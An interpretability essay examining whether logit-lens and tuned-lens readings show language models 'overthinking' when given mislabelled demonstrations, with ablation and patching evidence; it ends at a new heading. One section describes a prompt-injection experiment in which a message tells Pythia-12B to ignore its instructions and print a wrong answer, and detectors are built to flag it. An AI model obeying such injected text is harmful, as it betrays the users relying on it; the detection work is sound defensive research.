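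Suppose layer 16 represents the sentiment of a review as +1 or −1 along some direction. In ordinary text, the later layers turn +1 into a score difference of 3 in favour of "Positive", so the lens learns to multiply the value by 3. In a prompt with swapped labels, the later layers turn the same +1 into a difference of 1 in favour of "Negative". The lens still decodes "Positive" with odds of about 20 to 1, because its training text contained few or no cases like this. A lens trained on prompts with swapped labels would instead learn to multiply by −1 and decode "Negative" from the same vector. Accuracy at layer 16 would drop from 100% to 0% without any change in the model.

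A correct reading in the repeat therefore shows that the middle layer is in a state that leads to the right answer in ordinary text, but not that the model was heading for the right answer in that prompt. This somewhat weakens the case for the word "overthinking", which suggests that the model had settled on an answer and then abandoned it. It does less to weaken the claim that the layer contains information about the right answer in its usual form, since the lens could not exceed chance without that information. Training text also can't explain the original curves, because the logit lens isn't trained.

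Some later papers are relevant to how much the lens depends on its training text, though none of them uses mislabelled examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trained lenses for Pythia on 100 million tokens of web text with a different training algorithm. Their layer profiles closely matched those of the published lens (correlations of 0.94 to 0.99), so the choice between two general text collections seems to matter little. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trained lenses on prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and tested them on 100 other BoolQ prompts. The results differed little from those of the logit lens, but the experiment was exploratory, with a single random seed and only some of the layers. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trained its lens on Indian-language text, on the view that earlier uses had centred on English.

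None of these comparisons includes prompts in which later layers reverse the usual meaning of a state. One could train one lens on prompts with correct labels and another on prompts with false ones, then apply both to the same middle-layer vectors. If the two lenses gave opposite answers, the reading would depend on how the later layers behaved on the prompts used to train the lens. *The Convergence Gap* (2026), a study of how late in their layers instruction-tuned models settle on an output, treats tuned-lens curves as estimates and checks them against the raw lens, which is a sensible precaution until someone runs this test.

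### Detecting injected instructions

If misleading prompts change how predictions develop from layer to layer, a monitor might detect the prompts from those changes. Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text telling the model to disregard its instructions. They ran Pythia-12B on nine tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the tuned-lens probabilities of the possible answers at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the injected prompts.

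Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The better of the two detectors scored 1.00 on five tasks. In most of these, the attack had driven the model's accuracy far below chance, for example from 67.1% to 0% on BoolQ. The same detector scored 0.64 on the science questions in SciQ, where accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 62.6%. Detectors that used the logit lens did worse on most tasks.

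A simpler baseline did about as well. It measures how far a prompt's vector at a single middle layer lies from the vectors of normal prompts. It also scored 1.00 on the same five tasks, did better on SciQ (0.75) and on a task about the timing of events (1.00 against at most 0.74), and worse only on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions (0.57 against 0.81). Injected prompts evidently leave Pythia-12B in an unusual state by the middle of the network, and this state can be detected without decoding an answer from each layer.

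## What lens readings can get wrong, and how much of the result that could explain

The accuracy of a lens reading depends on the information in a layer's vector and how much of it the decoder can extract. A weak decoder could therefore explain part of the pattern Halawi and colleagues found, such as the similar accuracy with correct and false demonstrations in early layers. How much it could explain depends mostly on whether the decoder makes the same errors on both kinds of prompt.

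Suppose that at layer $l$ the lens decodes a share $r(l)$ of the inputs as well as a perfect decoder would, and ranks the rest at random. Call $r(l)$ the layer's readability. If a perfect decoder would score $A(l)$ and guessing scores $c$, the lens scores

$$a(l) = c + r(l)\,\big(A(l) - c\big).$$

If readability is the same for correct and false demonstrations, the measured accuracy gap is

$$\Delta(l) = r(l)\,\big(A_{\text{correct}}(l) - A_{\text{false}}(l)\big).$$

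An error common to both conditions can thus shrink a real gap, even to nothing, but it can't create one.

### Early layers that the lens can't read

For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the raw lens often predicts the token the model has just received. A sentiment prompt ends with a colon, so at a layer where this happens, the top prediction would be another colon. The two label words would share a small part of the remaining probability, and the difference between their probabilities might have little to do with the review.

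Suppose a model has roughly GPT-J's final accuracies, 65% with correct demonstrations and 37% with false ones, and guessing also gives 37%. In this model, the false labels have their full harmful effect by layer 3. Readability is zero up to layer 10, then rises linearly to one at layer 18.

| Layer | Readability | Accuracy, correct demonstrations | Accuracy, false demonstrations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
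| 10 | 0 | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 44% | 37% | 7 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 51% | 37% | 14 |
| 18 | 1 | 65% | 37% | 28 |
| 28 | 1 | 65% | 37% | 28 |

The critical layer is 14, eleven layers after the false labels took effect. If readability depended only on the model, the critical layer would be 14 on every dataset.

GPT-J's real curves rule out this extreme case. In the table, accuracy with false demonstrations stays at 37%, whereas GPT-J's rises alongside its accuracy with correct demonstrations for about a dozen layers and is still some 11 points above chance at layer 16. Where both curves rise above chance together, the lens is extracting something in both conditions, and similar accuracies suggest that the model's internal states are similarly good. Agreement between the curves is uninformative where both are at chance. The layers in between are hard to judge on a single dataset. At a readability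 of 0.1, a true gap of 28 points would appear as 2.8 points, not much more than the noise in the difference between two accuracies.

Halawi and colleagues mostly used models on which the lens works tolerably well, but the early layers may still be unreadable. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied three of the same models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B) and Llama3-8B. They found that the raw lens's top predictions in early layers came mainly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The rest of the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly random choice would usually be one of them. In early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the raw lens also gave the most common tokens far too little probability. Halawi and colleagues found in 2023 that this model's best exit layer was layer 5, and the low probabilities make it more likely that layer 5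 beat the last layer on some datasets by guessing.

Something like this must have happened on the SST-2 reviews with "A" and "B" as labels, where Halawi and colleagues observed overthinking even though stopping early did no better than chance.

### Drift and oversized entries

A vector may also contain the answer in a form that the unembedding decodes incorrectly. Belrose and colleagues found that the form of the representation drifts between the layers of Pythia-12B, and that a few entries vary far more than the others. These entries can distort a reading in two ways, only one of which harms accuracy.

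Before decoding, the lens divides the vector by a measure of the spread of its entries. One huge entry increases the divisor and shrinks all the score differences. If the divisor is five times too large, a difference of 2 in favour of "Positive" becomes 0.4, and the odds drop from 7.4:1 to about 1.5:1. If the factor is similar for every review, the ranking of the reviews stays the same, and so does calibrated accuracy.

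The huge entry lowers the lens's accuracy when it varies between reviews for reasons unrelated to sentiment and the unembedding gives it some weight in the difference between the label words' logits. Suppose sentiment moves this difference up or down by 0.5, and the huge entry adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. A median threshold then classifies 98% of reviews correctly. If the standard deviation is 1, it classifies only 69% correctly, although the vector contains just as much information about sentiment.

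Belrose and colleagues measured how quickly the layers' formats diverge by applying the tuned lens for one layer of Pythia-12B to the vectors of another. The predictions got only slightly worse between neighbouring layers. The penalty grew as the two layers' patterns of variation became less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78). A raw lens applies the top layer's format everywhere, so it should do worst at the bottom of the network and improve towards the top.

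The choice of decoder can also change the depth at which an answer appears to settle. Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a question as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. They compared it with the training step after which Pythia-12B's final answer to the same question stopped changing, on the view that hard questions should take longer by both measures. On eleven tasks without worked examples, tuned-lens depth had a positive rank correlation with the training step every time. Four of the tasks show how far the raw lens can differ:

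| Task | Tuned lens | Raw lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (paired questions) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| RTE (does a statement follow) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the raw lens on eight of the eleven tasks, though not on RTE, which is one of the 2023 study's fourteen datasets. The comparison is indirect, because these correlations concern single answers to ordinary questions, while a critical layer is averaged over a thousand prompts. Still, if the raw lens is wrong about the layer where answers settle on some tasks, I would not trust a critical layer found with it to be accurate to within a layer or two.

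Drift is a property of the layer, so it should affect both kinds of prompt about equally. But injected instructions leave Pythia-12B in an unusual state by its middle layer, and forty false labels might do something similar. If so, the lens could fit the false prompts worse than the correct ones, which would create part of the gap at middle layers. This couldn't explain the gap at the last layer, where the reading is the model's real output.

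### The scoring rule

Calibrated accuracy is an unusual measure, but it doesn't produce the decline by itself. Halawi and colleagues also found overthinking in GPT-J's raw accuracy on most datasets, though the readings at early layers were much noisier without calibration.

The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest why lens readings are less reliable in the early layers. They gave Pythia-6.9B four examples of sentiment classification and tracked the two label words through the layers. On average, "positive" ranked above "negative" until the last layer. As long as one label ranks higher for every review, raw accuracy stays at chance whether the demonstrations are correct or mislabelled. A critical layer based on raw accuracy could therefore mark the depth at which a default preference for one word wears off. Calibration removes this distortion.

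Even so, on the uncalibrated measures of Halawi and colleagues, the gap emerges only as the total probability of the label words rises. This is inevitable for top-1 accuracy, because both conditions score zero until a label is the most probable token. But raw accuracy only compares the labels with each other, so a gap could appear while the labels are still improbable.

There are two possible explanations for why the gap appears only in later layers. False labels may not influence the last position until the model starts choosing a label. Or they may influence it earlier, but the lens may not show this until the vector takes a form in which label words stand out. Both explanations would give the same curves.

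### Common words as early guesses

A trained lens also has trouble with early layers, although it fails differently. Gupta and colleagues cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top prediction for the next token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of these predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80% of the first-layer predictions differed from the last layer's. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as they gather information from the context.

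A tuned lens also predicts common words when it can extract nothing from a vector, so it is less clear whether the guess comes from the model or the lens.

Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in two ways. They first compared each token's average probability in early layers with its average at the last layer. The tuned lens matched the last-layer averages closely, while the raw lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This is weak reassurance, since a lens that had learned only the averages would match them too. In a more informative check, they retrained the tuned lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training objective by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. So the early vectors do seem to favour "the", though the test covers only that word.

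For the result on mislabelled examples, it matters little whether a guess based on word frequency comes from the model or the lens. Such a guess doesn't depend on whether the review is positive or negative, or on whether the demonstrations are correct or false, so it pulls the accuracy curves for both kinds of demonstration towards chance.

The multiple-choice results bear more directly on the critical layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the four models prompts with four worked examples from a general-knowledge test (MMLU), film reviews, an inference task and the paraphrase set MRPC. They tracked the average rank of each permitted answer with the tuned lens. In roughly the first half of the layers, the permitted answers rose from low in the vocabulary ranking to the top. In the remaining layers, their order changed until the model reached a final answer. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's top choice changed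 repeatedly and tended to be "A" in the middle layers.

They checked this division without any lens by replacing the vector at the answer position of an MMLU question with the vector from a film review at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D when the replacement was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the depth of this change matched the depth at which the tuned lens first showed only permitted answers in the top ranks.

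The match failed for Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the change too late. On film reviews, "neutral" ranked in the top two although it wasn't a permitted answer, and on MMLU a lower-case letter sometimes displaced a capital. The rule for finding a transition layer was therefore most easily thrown off by details of vocabulary in the newest of the four models.

If models assemble the set of possible answers before choosing among them, a lens reading can hardly show an accuracy gap between label words before the middle layers. We would then expect a gap to emerge around Llama2-7B's critical layers, 13 to 17 of 32, whatever labels the examples have.

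### Information that a probe finds and the lens doesn't

Jiao and colleagues' probes detected a corrupted rule at earlier layers than the logit lens did, but how much that difference means depends partly on the design of their tests. One of their tasks hides an arithmetic operator behind a question mark. A typical prompt contains the examples 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by the question 6 ? 3. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the right answer is 9, and a model that follows the odd example gives 3.

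The researchers tested four models, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3. Without examples, the models were right 32 to 42% of the time on this task, close to one in three. With four correct examples, they were right 83 to 99% of the time. For each of 60 questions and three random draws, the researchers made each of the four examples wrong in turn, which gave 720 comparisons between a clean prompt and one with a single wrong example.

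A separate linear probe for each operator and layer tested whether any example in the prompt used that operator. Half of the 600 training prompts didn't use the operator, and the other half used it in one to four of their four examples, in shuffled order. The probes detected both the right and the wrong operator mainly in layers 5 to 20, in models with 28 to 36 layers. When all the examples were correct, the probes for the wrong operators gave low readings, which is some evidence that the probes weren't merely fitting noise.

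Jiao and colleagues call the probe's output the model's "encoded confidence" in a rule. That is too strong, because they trained the probe to give the same answer whether one example or all four used the operator. Its output shows that the model has registered subtraction somewhere in the examples, but not how much weight subtraction has.

The lens readings and the accuracy figures come from related but different tasks. The accuracy figures come from the original question, which the models answered after reasoning step by step. The lens needed a different prompt because the token after "6 ? 3 =" should be a number, so the probability of the word "plus" there would be meaningless. The researchers instead asked which operation the question mark represents and offered "plus", "minus" and "multiplication". They also describe this change in their account of the probe tests, so the probes may have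 used the same prompt.

These are some of the lens probabilities they report, counting down from the latest layer shown:

| Layer, counted from the latest | Right rule, all examples correct | Right rule, one corrupted | Wrong rule, one corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| 9 | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
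| 12 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At the twelfth layer from the end, the lens shows nothing for either rule, even when all four examples agree. Both rules later become readable at almost equal strength, and the correct one becomes stronger than the other over the next few layers. Someone using only the lens would place the start of the conflict in the late layers, but information about the wrong example had already reached the middle of the network. The attention heads that reacted most strongly to a corrupted example were also concentrated in early-to-middle layers.

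Oskin reports a similar separation in his specially designed transformers. Most of their feed-forward units responded selectively to some feature of the text, but only about half had outputs that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The concepts that failed to decode were the abstract ones, which had no link to particular words in the middle layers and became decodable only in the final layers. A false labelling rule such as "call positive reviews negative" is similarly abstract, though his units are unlike those of an ordinary model.

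Unlike the other artifacts, this kind of unreadability can affect the two conditions differently. Suppose a positive review has put "Positive" 2 points ahead by layer 10 in the direction the lens uses. The labelling rule from the examples is also present by layer 10, but in a direction the lens ignores. After layer 14, the model converts the rule into 3 points for "Positive" if the examples were correct, or 3 points for "Negative" if they were false. The lens shows "Positive" leading by 2 in both conditions until layer 14. After that, "Positive" leads by 5 with correct examples and "Negative" leads by 1 with false ones. The curves show early agreement, a critical layer and a decline, even though the false rule was already present by layer 10.

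Halawi and colleagues suggest that a model encodes the correctness of a demonstration only after the critical layers. The probe results of Jiao and colleagues weaken the lens curves as evidence for this, because the critical layer may be where false information becomes readable as a label, many layers after it entered. Their results don't refute the suggestion itself. Noticing that an example uses subtraction is easier than noticing that a review has the wrong label, and the models in their tasks have no prior knowledge that the examples could contradict.

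The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues describe, could help find the layer where the false rule enters, because its matrix estimates what later layers will do with a vector. It might reveal, at an earlier layer, a false rule that the model is about to turn into a label. However, the matrix is an average over many prompts, and the average prompt has no mislabelled examples, so the lens might miss this conversion.

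### The fall that remains

None of the shared errors can explain why accuracy with false demonstrations rises above chance and then returns to it. In the simple model at the start, if the network's state never changed, measured accuracy would move from $c$ towards the final accuracy as readability grew. GPT-J's final accuracy with permuted labels is 37.4%, about the same as guessing, so the curve would have been flat, but measured accuracy is 47.7% at layer 16.

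The same model gives a rough correction for GPT-J. With correct demonstrations, accuracy is 27 points above guessing at layer 16 and 28.5 at the last layer. If the vectors at layer 16 were already as good as the final ones, that layer's readability would be about 0.95. Dividing the measured gap of 16.3 points by 0.95 gives 17.2, which is 61% of the final gap of 28.1, compared with 58% before the correction. Readability would then explain almost none of the widening after layer 16. If readability were much lower, GPT-J would have to be better at layer 16 than at the end even with correct examples, by a margin that nobody has reported.

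A lens curve can fall without the model abandoning an answer. In the table of lens probabilities above, the probability of the right rule drops from 0.624 to 0.230 and recovers to 0.532 when all the examples are correct. Conflict between examples can't have caused that drop, and the most likely cause is a change of format near the top of the network. If the researchers had measured only the corrupted prompts, the drop from 0.517 to 0.051 would have looked like the model abandoning the right answer.

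The fall in GPT-J's accuracy is less likely to be a lens error because it lasts to the final layer, where the reading involves no approximation. The higher accuracy before the fall is also hard to dismiss, since an untrained decoder is unlikely to beat guessing by 11 points on average unless the vectors contain something about the right answer. The later layers must then add something that favours the wrong labels, regardless of when the information behind it arrived. This argument is weak for GPT-NeoX, because its reading at layer 32 is less than one point more accurate than its output.

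## Tests that change the computation instead of only reading it

If GPT-J's later layers add something that favours the wrong labels, the model should answer more accurately without it. Ablation tests this by switching off part of the model and comparing the output with and without that part. The rest of the model still runs, and the experimenter reads the answer from the last layer as usual, without having to decode a middle-layer vector.

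Removing all the late layers gives the same reading as the logit lens (47.7% for GPT-J at layer 16), so it is not a separate test. Halawi and colleagues got more independent evidence by removing only the late layers' attention heads or only their feed-forward blocks.

### Late attention heads and late feed-forward blocks

"Late" here means above layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, above layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and above layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the fourteen real datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

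| Model | Demonstrations | Full model | Late heads off | Late feed-forward blocks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted labels | 37.42% | 47.58% | 37.97% |
| GPT-J | Correct labels | 65.54% | 64.46% | 65.84% |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted labels | 41.97% | 46.09% | 42.88% |
| GPT2-XL | Correct labels | 54.19% | 54.09% | 52.47% |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted labels | 45.19% | 44.44% | 44.78% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct labels | 61.68% | 60.86% | 56.78% |

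Removing GPT-J's late heads improves its performance with permuted labels by 10.2 points, almost as much as removing its late layers entirely. Removing only the late feed-forward blocks improves it by just 0.6 points. So the late heads cause nearly all of the loss in performance after layer 16, and they cause it even without the late feed-forward blocks.

The head ablation also checks the lens. With the late heads off, nothing more can reach the last position from the demonstrations, and the last twelve layers of GPT-J reduce to

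$$x^{m} = x^{m-1} + \text{FFN}^{m}(x^{m-1}), \qquad m = 17, \dots, 28.$$

In the altered model, the final answer depends only on $x^{16}$, as the lens reading does, but the feed-forward blocks process that vector before the unembedding. If layer 16 held right answers in a format that the unembedding decodes incorrectly unless the feed-forward blocks convert it first, the altered model would beat the lens. In GPT-J it scores 47.6% and the lens scores 47.7%, so there is no sign of such answers. In GPT2-XL the altered model scores 1.5 points higher than the lens, so such answers remain possible there. This test can't detect answers whose conversion needs attention heads.

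Removing the late heads shrinks GPT-J's accuracy gap from 28.1 points to 16.9. The remaining 60% or so comes from effects that the false labels have already had on the last position by layer 16.

Neither ablation helps GPT-NeoX, but this is a weak test of whether late heads are harmful in that model. Nearly all of its accuracy gap has already opened by layer 32, so the heads above that layer could add little to it. Removing the heads above layer 27, its other exit layer, would have been more informative. A smaller gap also isn't always an improvement. Turning off GPT-NeoX's late feed-forward blocks narrows the gap by 27%, but only because accuracy with correct demonstrations falls by 4.9 points.

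Halawi and colleagues predicted that the late heads would matter because they hypothesized that a model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only after the critical layers. The GPT-J result fits this hypothesis, but we would see the same result if the late heads copied labels that were available from the start, without using any information about correctness.

They also removed five GPT-J heads, chosen because they attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new input. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped.

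Newer models have shown gains of this kind too, as when Jiao and colleagues improved performance by over 10% by masking a few heads.

### What setting an output to zero does to the rest of the model

Both 2023 experiments replaced the outputs of the removed parts with zeros. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that if a head's output is usually far from zero, this gives later layers vectors unlike any the model normally produces, and performance can fall for that reason alone.

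Suppose a head copies swapped labels, adding 3 points towards "Negative" for every positive review and 3 points towards "Positive" for every negative one. Suppose it also adds the same large vector for every review, and later blocks depend on that vector. Setting the head's output to zero removes both contributions. As a remedy, the authors suggest that future work replace the output with its average. Over a balanced set of reviews, the two 3-point pushes cancel, so the average keeps the constant vector and drops the copied labels.

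Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing the output of one part of a model can hurt the model. The replacement can delete information the model was using, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the first kind of damage measures what the part contributed. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant output that does the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should supply "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused and 33.0% of the loss that the average output caused. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of a typical part's apparent importance when its output is set to zero, and using the average instead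 only partly corrects this.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations in image classifiers with zero was significantly less damaging than replacing them with their average.

The flaw probably matters less for GPT-J's result than these figures suggest. Spoofing normally makes a model worse, but GPT-J got better. Disruption could raise accuracy on datasets where false demonstrations had pushed it below chance, but only up to chance, and GPT-J without its late heads is about 10 points above the average chance level. Its accuracy with correct demonstrations also fell by only 1.1 points, so the model was still working.

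In two-label tasks, calibrated accuracy is also somewhat protected from the choice between replacing a head's output with zero and replacing it with its average. Using the average instead of zero adds the same vector for every review, and the median threshold cancels that vector's direct effect on the score difference, except for the change of scale in the normalisation. Any other effect on calibrated accuracy must come from how later layers respond to the vector. Li and Janson compared whole output distributions, so their comparison includes the full effect of a constant shift.

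An experimenter who substitutes averages must also choose which prompts to average over. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the average deletes information that varies across those prompts and preserves what is constant. With swapped labels, the copied label varies with the class of the input, so the average removes it. But if every example in every prompt were labelled "cat", a copying head would push towards "cat" each time, and the average would preserve the effect under study. The experimenter would then need to average over prompts with mixed labels.

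Another option is to replace a head's output with the output it produced on a different, randomly chosen input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled option, because the model actually produced every inserted value. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used a rougher variant that takes the replacement from a different head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) set 1% and 3% of the heads in two models to zero and, in a separate test, blocked only those heads' attention patterns. The last two papers also tested random heads for comparison.

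An ablation can use the right replacement value and still be coded wrongly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero single heads in GPT-2 small. An attention block multiplies the combined outputs of its heads by a matrix, and the program zeroed a slice after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads did not overlap. This error can't affect the removal of all late heads, because zeroing the whole output gives the same result before or after the mixing. It could affect the five-head test, but then the five chosen heads should have done no better than random ones.

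### Copying attention outputs from another prompt

Liu combined the logit lens with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. If copying a layer's values from a successful run into a failed one corrects the answer, the difference between those values affects the output.

The study covers six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The four main tasks each have two labels: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. The prompts have the same design as in Liu's lens test. Each contains eight examples, which either all carry the wrong label (a "garden-path" prompt) or have balanced labels (the control). On the dog-or-cat task, accuracy ranged from 0 to 12% with garden-path prompts and from 51 to 86% with control prompts. The three models that Liu tested on all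 four tasks stayed below 15% accuracy on every garden-path prompt type.

A model can get a garden-path prompt wrong by repeating the only label it has seen, whereas to give a permuted label it has to recognise the class of the new input and apply the false rule to it. Liu's other tests suggest that models restrict their answers to the labels in the prompt. When the eight examples carried a mixture of nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), four models gave these words 42 to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. With four animals as possible answers and the same label on every example, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero.

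Part of the effect is a constant preference for the label shown in the examples. When Liu applied Zhao and colleagues' correction to Pythia-1B, accuracy on the dog-or-cat task rose from 0 to 60%. The 2023 median rule is designed to discount this preference, so the two studies partly measure different things.

For the patching experiments on the dog-or-cat task, Liu ran the control prompt with the same test description, saved the attention output at the last position in chosen layers, and inserted it at the same place in the garden-path run. The measure of success is recovery,

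$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{garden path}}}{P_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{garden path}}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of "dog" for a dog description. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and 100% means that it restored the control's probability. Both models in the table have 16 layers.

| Model | Attention outputs from the control run | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Layer 7 | 47.8% |
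| Pythia-1B | Layers 7, 10 and 11 | 98.4% |
| Pythia-1B | Average over all 560 sets of three layers | 18.0% |
| Pythia-1B | Four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 14, the best single layer | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layers 9, 14 and 15 | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | All 16 layers | 100% |

In Pythia-1B, the patch at layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery is 84 to 112%. Copying the feed-forward outputs instead recovered only 6.0% at layer 7 and −0.4% at layer 11. When Liu tried every set of three layers, this set ranked second, and only 1.4% of the sets recovered more than 80%. A four-fold check on other orderings of the same eight examples gave an average recovery of 103%, but it didn't cover new examples.

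The Pythia result is good evidence that the false labels affect the answer mainly through attention in a few layers. It agrees with the GPT-J ablations comparing attention with feed-forward blocks, and it doesn't depend on the unembedding being able to decode a middle layer.

The Llama result is less localised. The best single layer recovers 6.7%, so five layers acting separately could recover at most about 34%, yet the five together recover 89%. The result in the last row of the table is guaranteed by the setup, so it isn't evidence. The last token is the same in both prompts, so the residual stream at that position starts out identical and only attention can make it differ. If every attention output comes from the control run, each feed-forward block receives the same input as in the control, and the model must reproduce the control's answer exactly.

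### Whether patching confirms the lens reading

Liu argues that the causal claim about the override doesn't depend on the lens, because its evidence comes from patching. This is true of the claim that certain attention outputs cause the wrong answer, but the only evidence that the middle layers had already computed "dog" comes from the lens.

A patch adds information from the control run as well as removing information from the original run. The control prompt contains the label "dog", so the copied attention outputs can carry "dog" into the patched run. Suppose the garden-path run has no information about the answer at layer 11, and "dog" and "cat" have equal logits. If a copied output adds 3 to the "dog" logit, the patched model will answer "dog" with odds of 20 to 1, even though the upper layers had no earlier answer to override. A run that had computed "dog" and then lost it would respond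 to the patch in the same way.

Switching heads off avoids this problem because it brings in nothing from another run. If the right answer is present in the middle layers, it should reappear once the heads that override it are gone. Liu tried this in Pythia-1B by zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted the false label. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the control prompt also fell. Liu attributes the result to the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* describes, in which other parts of a network compensate for a missing one. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if the garden-path run had never contained the answer. A probability near zero is also hard to interpret. Huang recommends using the logarithm of the probability in this range, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is tenfold but barely visible on an ordinary scale.

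The successful five-layer patch in Llama includes layers 7, 9 and 10, although the two kinds of prompt have similar lens accuracy at layers 9 to 11. If the attention outputs at these layers matter to the final answer, the two runs already differ there in a way that lens accuracy doesn't capture. This is consistent with the misleading labels taking effect in the middle of the network and becoming readable only later.

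Both methods also depend on the same control prompt, on which accuracy is 56% for Pythia-1B and 51% for Llama-3.2-1B, with standard deviations of 35 and 39 points. Liu reports 90 to 100% accuracy with no examples. A recovery of 98% therefore brings Pythia back only to its behaviour on a prompt where it labels dog descriptions correctly about half the time. Liu also ran the opposite case, with all labels "dog" and cat descriptions as the test, and found the same collapse in Pythia's outputs. But the patching and lens results cover only dog descriptions, so they can't show whether the patched model tells dogs from cats.

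A more direct check of the lens claim would copy the last-position vector at layer 11 of the garden-path run into a prompt with no examples. If the remaining layers then answered "dog" for dog descriptions and "cat" for cat descriptions, the vector would have held the answer in a form the model can use. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a study of models that give way to a user's mistaken opinion, patched the state at the critical layer in both directions, from a plain question into the run with the opinion and from that run into the plain one. The second patch tests whether the late state is enough to produce the wrong answer, which Liu's one-way patches do not test.

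Patching may not identify a late cause even when the logit lens shows a late split. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compared runs that contained a right and a wrong answer. Under the logit lens, the preference for the right answer in the wrong-answer run fell far below one half in the late layers, to 0.08 in the largest models. Copying the residual stream from the right-answer run one layer at a time identified no layer or group of layers as responsible. In StableLM-2 1.6B, the patch restored the right answer roughly in full at every layer, including the earliest.

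## What the correct middle-layer answer shows about the model's knowledge

Halawi and colleagues never set out a full case for their conjecture that a model given false demonstrations "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one. But their measurements suggest an argument with three premises:

1. With false demonstrations, the logit lens decodes the right label at a middle layer more often than chance.
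2. It does so along a direction that the model itself uses to produce its output.
3. Later layers replace the right label with a false one.

The conclusion would be that the model knows the right answer and gives another.

"Knows" could mean that the model can give the right label, as when it classifies the same review correctly in a prompt without examples. This can be tested without a lens. "Knows" could also mean that, in the run with the false examples, the model reaches the right answer before producing the wrong one. The conjecture needs this stronger sense, because a model can't withhold an answer it never reached during the run.

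The first premise is secure for GPT-J, but it covers few inputs. If layer 16 held the right answer for a share $k$ of inputs and guessed on the rest, its accuracy with permuted labels would be $k + (1-k) \times 0.37 = 0.477$, which makes $k$ about 17%. The same calculation gives 45% for the full model with correct demonstrations. The estimate for layer 16 is rough because the layer may already favour the false label on some inputs, in which case it must hold the right one on more than 17%, though still on a minority.

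Suppose that layer 16 favours "Positive" for a favourable review and that the model finally answers "Negative", as the swapped examples suggest. At least three accounts fit this:

- **Override.** By layer 16 the model has reached an answer to the question in the prompt, and later layers discard it.
- **Default.** Layer 16 shows what the model would answer with no examples, because their labels have barely influenced the last position yet. The later layers take in the examples for the first time, so they aren't reversing a decision.
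- **Relabelling.** Layer 16 holds a description of the review as favourable, which happens to resemble the word "Positive". The examples teach that favourable reviews get the word "Negative", and the later layers apply this rule. The model then answers the question that the prompt poses, and the experimenters score it by a different labelling.

### Labels with no meaning of their own

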